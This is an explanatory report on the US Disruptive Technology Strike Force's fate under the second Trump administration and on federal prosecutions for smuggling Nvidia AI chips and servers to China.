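# The US Disruptive Technology Strike Force under the second Trump administration

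## What was the Strike Force before January 2025?

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force is a joint effort of the US Departments of Justice and Commerce to keep advanced American technology from hostile governments, chiefly those of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It mainly investigates and prosecutes people who break US export law. The Biden administration launched it on 16 February 2023 and ran it for just under two years. It is harder to establish what happened to it after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, partly because of the kind of body it was.

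Matthew Olsen and Matthew Axelrod led the Strike Force, and both left in January 2025. Olsen was the Assistant Attorney General in charge of the Justice Department's National Security Division. Axelrod was the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that writes and enforces controls on exports with both civilian and military uses and issues licenses for them. The Department of Justice's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* (2023) lists the two departments' partners as the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations (the investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security) and 14 US Attorneys' Offices (the local federal prosecutors) in 12 metropolitan regions from Boston to San Jose.

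The departments never fully defined "disruptive technology". They gave examples (supercomputing, artificial intelligence, advanced manufacturing equipment, quantum computing, biosciences) and described the uses they feared, such as better calculations for weapons design, faster military decisions and unbreakable codes. The law firm Steptoe noted that the scope was unclear, and the early cases support this. One of the first five concerned parts for civilian airliners, and another concerned the source code for self-driving cars.

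### A partnership of existing agencies

Prosecutors and agents in each region formed a local "cell", supported by analysts at the agencies' Washington headquarters. In February 2024 Olsen and Axelrod expanded the Strike Force at a two-day summit in Phoenix. They added the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which investigates crimes affecting the Defense Department, and new teams in North Carolina, Texas and Georgia. BIS counted 17 locations after the expansion, up from 14, while the Department of Justice's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit* reports 15 local cells. The counts differ because New York and Washington each had two prosecutors' offices.

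The departments cited no statute or executive order when they launched the Strike Force. The best evidence of its funding is the budget requests they sent to Congress a year later, neither of which proposed an increase for it. In its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for $223.4 million and 611 positions, split among management, export administration and export enforcement. It itemised eight increases, including new computer systems, work on AI and more officers abroad. The Strike Force appears in the description of the enforcement staff's work, which was to "Partner, as practicable, with federal law enforcement agencies", including through the Strike Force. In the Department of Justice's *FY 2025 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* (2024), the National Security Division sought $143.5 million, with a single programme increase, for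 cyber threats. It gave the Strike Force a few sentences in a passage about foreign theft of technology.

Either base budget could still include unlabelled money for the Strike Force. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But BIS spent most of the recent increases on its response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and on a new office for securing communications supply chains.

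There is also no sign that the Strike Force had a separate workforce. Its prosecutors and agents were on their own agencies' payrolls. Axelrod (2024), in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, said BIS had only about 150 agents and 40 analysts for all its enforcement work, compared with more than 32 million exports of dual-use items (those with both civilian and military applications) in 2021. Axelrod said that every investigation they took on was implicitly a choice not to pursue others. On that view, the Strike Force was mostly a decision about which cases should come first.

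The Strike Force would therefore be easy to end, since it has no founding law to repeal and, on this evidence, no dedicated appropriation to cancel. The two departments could drop the name while the same agents and prosecutors continued the same cases, or keep the name and move the agents to other work. Neither step would require a public act. Some of the priorities also existed within BIS independently of the Strike Force. Axelrod had made them part of managers' annual performance plans, and reported that the share of cases involving a priority technology, user or use had risen in a year from 70% to more than 85%.

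### Licences, crimes and the chip controls

The main law the Strike Force enforced was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gave BIS's export regulations a permanent legal basis. *In the ‘Strike Zone’*, an article by lawyers in the New York Law Journal, reduces those regulations to four questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Most exports don't need a licence, but depending on the answers, an exporter may need BIS's permission to send that item to that destination or buyer, or for that use.

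Shipping goods without a required licence is a violation, and so is lying to get one. A common method is diversion, in which the seller declares a harmless buyer in one country and the goods travel on to a forbidden one. A wilful violation, meaning roughly that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, is a crime carrying up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness.

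Steptoe counted ECRA charges in only two of the first five Strike Force cases. Prosecutors brought the rest under laws against smuggling, wire fraud, bank fraud, money laundering, and theft of trade secrets, and under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most US sanctions.

The most important rule for AI is the one BIS issued on 7 October 2022, four months before the Strike Force's launch. It required a licence to send China the most powerful computing chips, meaning those above set thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading graphics processing units (GPUs) for training AI models. Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 BIS changed the thresholds to cover those too. BIS also extended the licence requirement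 to dozens of other countries through which chips might pass.

On the same day in October, BIS changed its policy on end-use checks, in which US officials visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be. If a foreign government had not scheduled a check within 60 days of a request, BIS would propose adding the company due to be checked to its Unverified List. After 120 days, it would propose adding the company to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive some or all US goods. China's commerce ministry began scheduling visits much faster, and BIS completed 116 checks on 99 Chinese entities in fiscal 2023.

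### How a case moved

The Strike Force got leads from intelligence agencies, banks, and companies that reported their own breaches in the hope of a lighter penalty. Banks file reports on suspicious payments with the Treasury, and BIS had arranged for them to tag any that looked like export evasion. By December 2024, BIS analysts had read more than 1,400 tagged reports and acted on over 160 of them by sending a new lead to agents, adding to an open case or preparing an Entity List proposal.

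Agents from BIS, the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations or the Defense Department's investigative service then investigated, often jointly. If the evidence pointed to a crime, a US Attorney's Office brought the charges, working with trial attorneys from the National Security Division. BIS cannot prosecute, but it can fine a company administratively, without going through a criminal court. It can also issue a temporary denial order, which bars the named party from exporting anything covered by the US regulations and from receiving or taking part in such exports. These orders last 180 days and BIS can renew them, since 2023 for a full year in some cases where the violations form a pattern.

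Criminal and administrative enforcement often ran in parallel. In May 2023 agents arrested Oleg Patsulya and another Russian national over a scheme to obtain aircraft parts for Russian airlines. BIS issued a denial order against both men and five other parties, which cut off their supply long before the criminal case ended. Both men pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate ECRA and to launder money, and in April 2025 they were sentenced to 70 months and two years.

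Other cases did not lead to criminal charges. TE Connectivity, a Pennsylvania manufacturer, told BIS that it had shipped low-level items without a licence to parties tied to Chinese military electronics programmes, and paid a $5.8 million penalty. BIS counted this as a Strike Force result.

### The cases to the end of 2024

The Strike Force charged 14 cases in its first year. In the Department of Justice's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024), the department also credited it with temporary denial orders against 29 entities, among them airlines and freight forwarders. Five more cases followed in an announcement of September 2024, which Export Compliance Daily (2024) summarised. These are the two batches by destination:

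| Announcement | Russia | China | Iran | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, to February 2024 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| September 2024 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Both | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 |

Contributors to the New York Law Journal wrote that over half of the charged cases involved Russia, but the itemised lists put it at nine of 19. Whether Russia exceeds half depends on how the case against Hans De Geetere is counted. Prosecutors accused De Geetere, a Belgian, of procuring military-grade accelerometers. The Justice Department listed his case under China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement* review for 2023 gave the destinations as China and Russia. In November 2024 prosecutors also charged a Virginia company and two of its executives with shipping electronics to Russia. Adding that case makes ten of 20, or 11 if De Geetere's counts for both countries, so "about half" is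 the safer description.

Most of the Russian cases involved ordinary electronics with military uses, often diverted through third countries. Prosecutors accused Denis Postovoy, a Russian citizen living in the United States, of buying drone components from unsuspecting American firms and shipping them through Hong Kong and Europe. Three of the four China cases in the first year instead involved employees accused of stealing their employers' files, including blueprints for missile-detection sensors.

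The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement* review for 2024 reports 26 criminal cases since the launch, 15 of them from that calendar year. (The first-year figure of 14 runs to February 2024, so it overlaps with the 15.) About half a dozen of the 26 cases fall outside the two batches and the Virginia prosecution, enough to make the Russian share noticeably higher or lower.

It is unclear whether the Strike Force produced these cases or gave a shared label to work already under way. Axelrod described the total, then 25, as a 50% increase in such actions over the previous two years. But Steptoe observed that the first five generally came from investigations that began before the Strike Force existed. Some increase was also likely without the Strike Force, because the invasion of Ukraine had led to many new controls on Russia and therefore more offences to find.

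None of the 19 itemised cases, as the government described them, involved the export of AI chips to China. They did involve many semiconductors of other kinds. For example, Ilya Kahn, a businessman in Brooklyn and Los Angeles, was charged with sending hundreds of thousands of them through China to a sanctioned Russian firm.

The closest case to an AI chip case was the March 2024 arrest of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets while pursuing business with Chinese companies. Olsen tied the arrest to the Strike Force in the Department of Justice's announcement. According to a later department release, the stolen files covered the architecture of Google's own AI chips and its GPU systems. The case involved designs, and no restricted hardware crossed a border.

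This seems at odds with the leadership's stated priorities. In early 2024, Lisa Monaco, the Deputy Attorney General who had announced the Strike Force, called AI a top enforcement priority for it. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since the chip controls were barely two years old at the end of 2024 and smuggling investigations are slow. BIS was aware of the problem. Its March 2024 budget request included $4 million for data analysis, with more than 450 automated alerts, and gave the example of a sudden rise in shipments of AI chips to countries that might be passing them on.

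## Does the Strike Force still operate, and who runs export enforcement now?

There is no sign that either the Justice Department or the Commerce Department formally ended the Strike Force after January 2025, and in April 2025 the Justice Department credited it with a case. But the Justice Department did not mention it in two major chip-smuggling announcements, in December 2025 and March 2026. The agencies behind it still work together, under almost entirely new leaders. Most likely, the partnership continues in some form but its name has largely dropped out of use.

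### The new leadership

In a 2024 press release, the Department of Justice tied leadership of the Strike Force to the two posts that Olsen and Axelrod then held. When both left in January 2025, the role passed, at least formally, to their successors.

At the Justice Department, Sue Bai headed the National Security Division in April 2025, and John Eisenberg was Assistant Attorney General by that December. At Commerce, David Peters holds Axelrod's old post, which he had taken by October 2026. He oversees the Office of Export Enforcement, the part of BIS whose agents investigate violations. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler runs BIS as a whole, under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

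Eisenberg's statements on enforcement are firm but general. In the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, from December 2025, he promised to "vigorously enforce our export-control laws". In the department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), about an arrest near Los Angeles, he called SI (Super Intelligence, the administration's official term for all AI since September 2026) "the defining technology of the era". Peters said in the same release that BIS was "committed to using all lawful means" to protect national security and hold violators accountable. These are standard lines for a press release, and neither official mentioned the Strike Force.

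Kessler was still Under Secretary in early December 2026 but was under pressure. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists him among those involved in a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. Raw Story's *GOP leader calls out Trump official as 'the one that's guilty'* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, blamed Kessler rather than Lutnick for what the site called the "Nvidia spy scandal".

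The Attorney General has changed too. Trump fired Pam Bondi in April 2026 (Smith, *Senate Confirms Todd Blanche as Attorney General*, 2026). Blanche, then the Deputy Attorney General, began running the department on 2 April, and the Senate confirmed him as Attorney General by 50–49 on 8 August (Russo, *Senate Confirms Blanche as AG, 50–49*, 2026). This may mean less change than it seems. Bondi had made the Deputy Attorney General responsible for carrying out the charging policy she issued in February 2025, so overseeing it was already part of Blanche's job as Deputy.

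### Bondi's memos of February 2025

Bondi took office on 5 February 2025 and that day sent all Justice Department staff two memos that reorganised its national security work.

In the Department of Justice's *Total Elimination of Cartels and Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2025), Bondi closed Task Force KleptoCapture, an interagency group that enforced the sanctions and export controls imposed on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. The group was best known for pursuing Russian oligarchs' assets. Bondi also closed the department's Kleptocracy Team and its Kleptocracy Asset Recovery Initiative. Their lawyers were to return to their prior posts, and the resources were to go to fighting drug cartels.

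Bondi also loosened the National Security Division's control over some charges under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law. For an initial 90 days, local prosecutors could file most such charges with 24 hours' notice to the division instead of its approval, but only against members and associates of cartels and similar groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. The procedure for ordinary cases about exports to China or Russia did not change.

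The second memo, the Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025), affected export work more directly. In it, Bondi closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the National Security Division's Corporate Enforcement Unit. According to *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, the Corporate Enforcement Unit was created in 2023 and pursued companies for national security offences, most notably sanctions evasion and export control violations. Its work overlapped with the Strike Force's at least as much as KleptoCapture's did.

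Bondi sent the unit's staff back to their previous posts and did not say who would take over its cases. This may have done only limited damage to enforcement, because the unit was part of the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, which prosecutes export cases alongside local US Attorneys. Some of the unit's lawyers may have returned to that work. The section has since won a guilty plea in a chip case from at least one company, a small Houston firm.

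Neither memo mentions the Strike Force or sets policy on export cases. The words "export control" appear only in the name of the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, in a passage on the laws about unregistered foreign agents. Bondi told the section to bring criminal charges under those laws only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, and otherwise to rely on civil enforcement and guidance.

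Bondi closed other groups by name but did not mention the Strike Force, which is mildly reassuring. None of the older policies she listed for rescission concerned exports, either. Still, export enforcement was not near the top of her agenda. Her list of threats begins with illegal immigration and cartels and includes "hostile nation states" only near the end. She moved two other joint task forces, one on human smuggling and one on the gang MS-13, into the Attorney General's own office and told the National Security Division to support them. She did not elevate the Strike Force in this way, and the division, which co-led the Strike Force, now had more work elsewhere.

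### Evidence that the Strike Force survives

The best evidence that the Strike Force outlived the memos is a criminal complaint that federal prosecutors in New York made public on 1 April 2025. They accused two Iranians, Hossein Akbari and Reza Amidi, and their company, Rah Roshd, of obtaining American parts for Iran's military drones. The two men allegedly posed as representatives of other companies, using an email address that misspelled one company's name, and paid suppliers through shell companies in the United Arab Emirates. The Treasury announced sanctions on a related network the same day. In its announcement of the charges, *Iranian Company and Two Iranian Nationals Charged*, the Department of Justice said the day's actions "were coordinated through" the Strike Force.

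This was almost eight weeks after Bondi's memos, so the memos did not end the Strike Force. But the case is weaker evidence that the Strike Force was starting new work, because investigators had probably been working on it since well before Trump returned to office. The alleged scheme began in January 2020, and Ukraine's air force shot down a drone containing the American parts in September 2022.

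In September 2025, lawyers wrote in the New York Law Journal that the Strike Force "remains in operation". But their most recent example was the Iranian case, so the article adds little independent support.

The April 2025 announcement is the last known official statement that clearly credits the Strike Force, and the only confirmed one since Trump returned to office. The Justice Department issues many press releases, so a later credit may well exist. But the name is absent from two announcements where one would expect it: the December 2025 release on a smuggling network and the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026.

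| Announcement | Alleged exports | Credits the Strike Force? | Investigators and prosecutors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Drone parts to Iran | Yes | National Security Division, FBI, US Attorney for eastern New York |
| December 2025 | Nvidia GPUs to China | No | BIS, FBI, Homeland Security Investigations, National Security Division, US Attorney for southern Texas |
| March 2026 | AI servers to China | No | BIS, FBI, National Security Division, US Attorney for southern New York |

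The omissions matter because AI was a top priority for the Strike Force's original leaders, and these cases involved the kind of hardware they had not managed to bring a case over. In the December release, Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's Counterintelligence Division, praised "interagency cooperation" without mentioning the Strike Force, which was set up to provide it. The department used the label "Operation Gatekeeper" instead.

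A more innocent explanation is that a new administration has reasons to prefer its own labels to its predecessor's. The working arrangements look much the same as before. In both chip cases, local US Attorneys are working with the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, using investigations by BIS and the FBI. In October 2026, officials from the National Security Division, the FBI, BIS and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service all commented on the Los Angeles arrest.

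However, this cooperation is weak evidence that the Strike Force still operates, because the same agencies worked together before it existed. Outsiders can't tell from a list of participating agencies whether the local cells and their shared analysts are still in place.

The "archived content" banner on the Justice Department's page for its video *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Year One conference* is not evidence that the Strike Force has closed. The banner warns that the information may be outdated, and the page was last updated on 5 February 2025, the date of Bondi's memos. But the department seems to have been archiving its old pages in general. The same banner appears on ordinary older announcements, such as *Iranian National Charged with Unlawfully Procuring Microelectronics Used in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, and the department updated at least one other old release on 6 February.

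### From Russia to China

Closing KleptoCapture was an early sign that Russia would matter less. Fortune (2025) described it as one of several moves pointing to a different approach to Russia. The New York Law Journal article similarly quotes an observer at BIS's 2025 annual conference as saying that enforcement against China was "hot, Russia not so much", although Lutnick still spoke of a great-power conflict involving Iran and Russia as well as the "relentless threat" from China.

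The major announcements fit that description. About half of the Strike Force's itemised cases up to the end of 2024 involved Russia, but the large cases of December 2025, March 2026 and October 2026 all concerned AI hardware for China. In the March announcement, Rozhavsky said export violations were "among the FBI's highest priorities".

Three prominent cases are too few to show how the whole caseload has changed, and older Russian cases, such as Patsulya's, kept moving through the courts. Some of the shift would probably have happened under any president. The smuggling alleged in the December and March cases began in 2024, when Biden was in office. By then the chip controls had been in force long enough for agents to uncover large schemes.

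Iran remained a target throughout. Trump ordered a "maximum pressure" campaign against it on 4 February 2025, the day before Bondi's memos, and Bai cited that pressure when announcing the April case. The case also involved Russia, whose military had been flying the drone that Ukraine shot down.

### The state of BIS

BIS's current enforcement resources are less clear. The most useful baseline is still Axelrod's count of about 150 agents in 2024. There are no certain figures for BIS's agents, overseas officers, staff departures or budget in 2025 and 2026, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

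The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in September 2026 that fines for export violations were rising while government training and outreach had slowed (*Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*). *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), another CSIS analysis, also describes the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

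Higher penalties are not good evidence of a larger staff, because a small team can impose a few very large fines, often at the end of investigations that began years earlier. Less outreach could also weaken enforcement, because a company that doesn't understand the rules is less likely to notice and report its own violations.

CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (November 2026) reports that some former officials describe "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. Former employees may have grievances, but they were also in a position to see which leads produced no results. Their account is compatible with the rise in penalties, since BIS could punish some companies more heavily while neglecting other cases.

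BIS may also have lost some control over the rules it enforces. On 15 November 2026 it issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, meant to stop users from getting around the export restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff. Writing export rules is one of BIS's main jobs, but other parts of the government decided the policy for at least this one.

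## Which AI chip smuggling cases have been brought, and how have they fared?

Since August 2025, federal prosecutors have brought at least five major cases over the alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. This is a change in what prosecutors pursue, since none of the Strike Force's itemised cases up to the end of 2024 involved such exports. At least two men, Alan Hao Hsu and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, have pleaded guilty, as has Hsu's small company. The claims against most of the other defendants have not yet been proven in court.

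| Defendants, court and date announced | Hardware alleged | Route alleged | Main charges | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang, Los Angeles, August 2025 | Nvidia GPUs, including H100s, worth millions of dollars | Malaysia | Exporting without licences | Charged; later progress unclear |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, Tampa, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten H100 supercomputers stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | ECRA violations, smuggling, money laundering | Charged; later progress unclear |
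| Hsu, Hao Global, Yuan and Gong, Houston, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | Singapore and Hong Kong; later Canada | Smuggling; conspiracy to violate ECRA | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong pleaded not guilty, and the judge postponed their trial |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun, New York, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Conspiracies to violate ECRA, smuggle and defraud the United States | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large |
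| Lui, Los Angeles, October 2026 | Over $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Three counts, including conspiracy to violate ECRA | Charged |

### The New York case

The largest case concerns servers, the computers that hold GPUs in data centres. All three defendants had links to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant. The indictment refers only to a US manufacturer, which AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) describes as "widely believed to be Super Micro".

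According to the Department of Justice's March summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. The defendants and the executives then allegedly produced false records showing Company-1 as the end user, so that the manufacturer would approve the orders. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes, which then went to China without a licence.

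Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The total for the two years could be much higher, but prosecutors do not say in the release that all of the servers went to China.

In August 2025 the manufacturer's compliance team audited the servers stored by its customer, Company-1, and recorded 2,107, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at non-working replicas, that the defendants had staged thousands of them where Company-1 was supposedly keeping its purchases, and that the real servers had already left for China. EconoTimes also reports, citing the indictment, that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia, which would make the audit look even weaker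 if true.

Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again that December, when the Commerce Department came to inspect. On 18 December, the day before the visit, cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moving these onto the dummies and their boxes, and repacking everything. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and made false statements to a Commerce officer.

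### Why the inspections were easy to fool

If the allegations are right, Company-1 could show inspectors a plausible warehouse, the right number of boxes and matching serial numbers without needing any working servers. A better test would be to switch on a random sample of servers and read the identifiers stored in their chips. That would be slow with thousands of servers, and the inspectors would need power, equipment and a cooperative buyer.

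Sun and the other broker also knew when the inspectors were coming, which gave them time to relabel the dummies. Surprise visits are hard to arrange abroad because BIS usually depends on the host government to schedule checks. BIS's 2022 policy penalises companies whose governments delay checks, but it doesn't stop a buyer from using the time before a check to prepare.

Better inspections would still have come too late to save the $510 million of servers, which were gone by mid-May 2025, about three months before the company's audit and seven months before the Commerce visit. A perfect check in August would have found them missing, which could have stopped later orders and led to earlier arrests.

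The manufacturer's compliance staff had a further disadvantage because one of the people allegedly deceiving them was a co-founder and board member. Compliance teams rely heavily on paperwork and on what colleagues tell them about customers, and in this case the false documents allegedly came from both the customer and senior people inside the company.

The checks still have some value. The prospect of inspections forced the conspirators to obtain thousands of replicas and handle them in front of cameras, and the footage is now among the most vivid evidence in the case. Prosecutors brought charges three months after the Commerce visit. They have described the replicas as an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer was fooled.

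### Sun's plea and the case against Liaw

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, AsiaOne reported. Three match charges in the March indictment: conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice, was new. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, five weeks after Sun entered the plea in court. The later date may be when the agreement was filed or became public.

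Under the agreement, Sun must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask for it. He is under home detention in New York, and his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027.

Sun's guilty plea is the best confirmation so far that the scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and still denied the charges after Sun's plea (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). He is due in court on 3 May 2027, possibly for the start of his trial. If Sun testifies, he could describe the scheme from the inside, though Liaw's lawyers will presumably argue that he is hoping for a lighter sentence. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains a fugitive.

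### Operation Gatekeeper

The most detailed admissions have come from the Houston case, in which Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Prosecutors announced the pleas on 8 December, and the local US Attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called the result the first conviction in an AI diversion case, as the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025) reported.

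According to Hsu's plea agreement, which CyberScoop obtained, the scheme involved more than 7,000 H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. The Department of Justice valued them at at least $160 million and traced over $50 million of Hsu's funding to wire transfers from China.

The Wire China reconstructed the events from court documents. Hsu bought from Lenovo, a computer company with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. In October 2024 Hao Global paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was American, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. Lenovo says Hsu deceived it. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina, and they were flown from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

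The next order was much bigger, at $55.6 million for 300 baseboards holding 2,400 GPUs. Hsu named a Thai AI company as the user, but the buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. This time BIS agents intercepted the first shipment in Atlanta in February 2025.

Hsu then turned to a network of warehouses around New York City. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who ran a small IT business there, directed workers through a group chat of 20 to 30 people. The workers covered Nvidia's name with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. Investigators found five such shipments that had passed through the warehouses. The smugglers declared them as "adapters" and exported them to Canada, and the shipments probably went on to China from there.

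Agents caught the ring after a tip in May 2025 about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent in an undercover officer and quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought the chips had been stolen, and a person linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover officer $1 million to get them back. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly organised a team to inspect the chips first. The team inspected them in a BIS warehouse while agents watched on camera. Someone then wired the ransom to an account the government controlled. When the smugglers arrived with three lorries the next day, agents detained the chips.

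The $160 million therefore includes both chips that left the country and chips that agents stopped. The department also reported seizing more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. The value of the chips that reached China could be well below $160 million, though the first Lenovo order and the Canadian shipments suggest it was not small.

Hsu was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026 and faced up to ten years in prison. It is unclear whether the hearing went ahead or what sentence he received.

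Yuan and Gong have pleaded not guilty. Yuan is charged with conspiring to violate ECRA, and Gong with conspiring to smuggle, which carries up to ten years in prison. Their trial was due to start in mid-June 2026, but a dispute arose in the case over presidential papers. On the day prosecutors announced the case, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026), lawyers for one of the men argued that more information about the deliberations behind that decision might help prove his innocence.

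Judge Kenneth Hoyt initially sided with the defence, ordering prosecutors to hand over non-public White House material and indicating he could dismiss the case if they refused. But on 15 June he accepted that prosecutors had already met their obligations, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026), and postponed the trial.

The prosecutors' legal position seems fairly strong. They say exports of these chips still needed a licence at the time of the alleged scheme in 2025, and a later change of policy would not excuse exporting without one. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the National Security Division, suggested to Bloomberg Tax that prosecutors call a Commerce licensing officer to explain this to the jury. They may find it harder to persuade jurors that the exports were a serious threat, because the president has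 since approved sales of one of the two models.

### The Florida and California cases

The Tampa case is smaller but involves a similar method. In the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors accuse Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li of using their company, Janford Realtor, which never took part in a property deal, as a front. Brian Raymond allegedly supplied GPUs through his electronics company in Alabama. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was in the country on a student visa.

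The indictment covers four export attempts. Two allegedly succeeded, sending 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. The group allegedly received $3.89 million from China. Ho faces the most charges, including four ECRA violations and nine counts of money laundering, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

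The earliest of the five cases is against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, whose company, ALX Solutions, allegedly shipped chips to China without licences over about three years. The BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reports that the shipments included H100s. Agents searched the company's office and seized the defendants' phones. According to the Department of Justice, the phones held messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US law. Such messages matter because shipping records alone rarely prove that a violation was wilful.

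Greg Lui's case is far larger. He owned Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles, and allegedly sold servers to China without licences from 2023 to 2024 (CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer* (2026)). *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) describes a route through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. In the Department of Justice announcement, the FBI's Roman Rozhavsky alleged that Lui had sold the technology to "the Chinese government". This is a more serious claim than prosecutors have made in the Houston case, where the buyers were companies.

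Lui's shipments also show why border checks catch so little. EconoTimes reports that the paperwork appeared valid when the servers left the United States. Prosecutors said exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not need a licence at the time, so a customs officer had little reason to stop a box labelled for either. The export was a crime because the exporter knew where the box would go next. To close this gap, Commerce said on 16 November 2026 that advanced chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Smugglers could still lie in a licence application, but BIS would see the buyer's name before the chips left.

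Some of the five cases may have moved further than the public announcements suggest. EconoTimes reviewed five chip prosecutions, including those in Tampa, Houston and New York and the one against Lui, and found guilty pleas, judgments and "one decision excluding key evidence". It does not name the case in which the judge excluded evidence, or describe the evidence. The ruling could wreck the prosecution if it excluded a confession or a defendant's phone messages, but might hardly matter if it excluded one document among many. It is a reason for caution about the untested cases, though it can't be linked to any particular one.

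### How much smuggling the cases capture

In all five cases, an intermediary allegedly hid a Chinese buyer, and most of the goods went through Southeast Asia. The smugglers mostly got their hardware by lying to legitimate sellers or with help from insiders. Much of the burden of detecting smuggling therefore falls on companies such as Lenovo and Super Micro, which deal with the customer before any government official does. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that the question for Lenovo was whether it should have investigated its customer more carefully. Lenovo says its compliance programme is rigorous and that it cooperated fully with the authorities.

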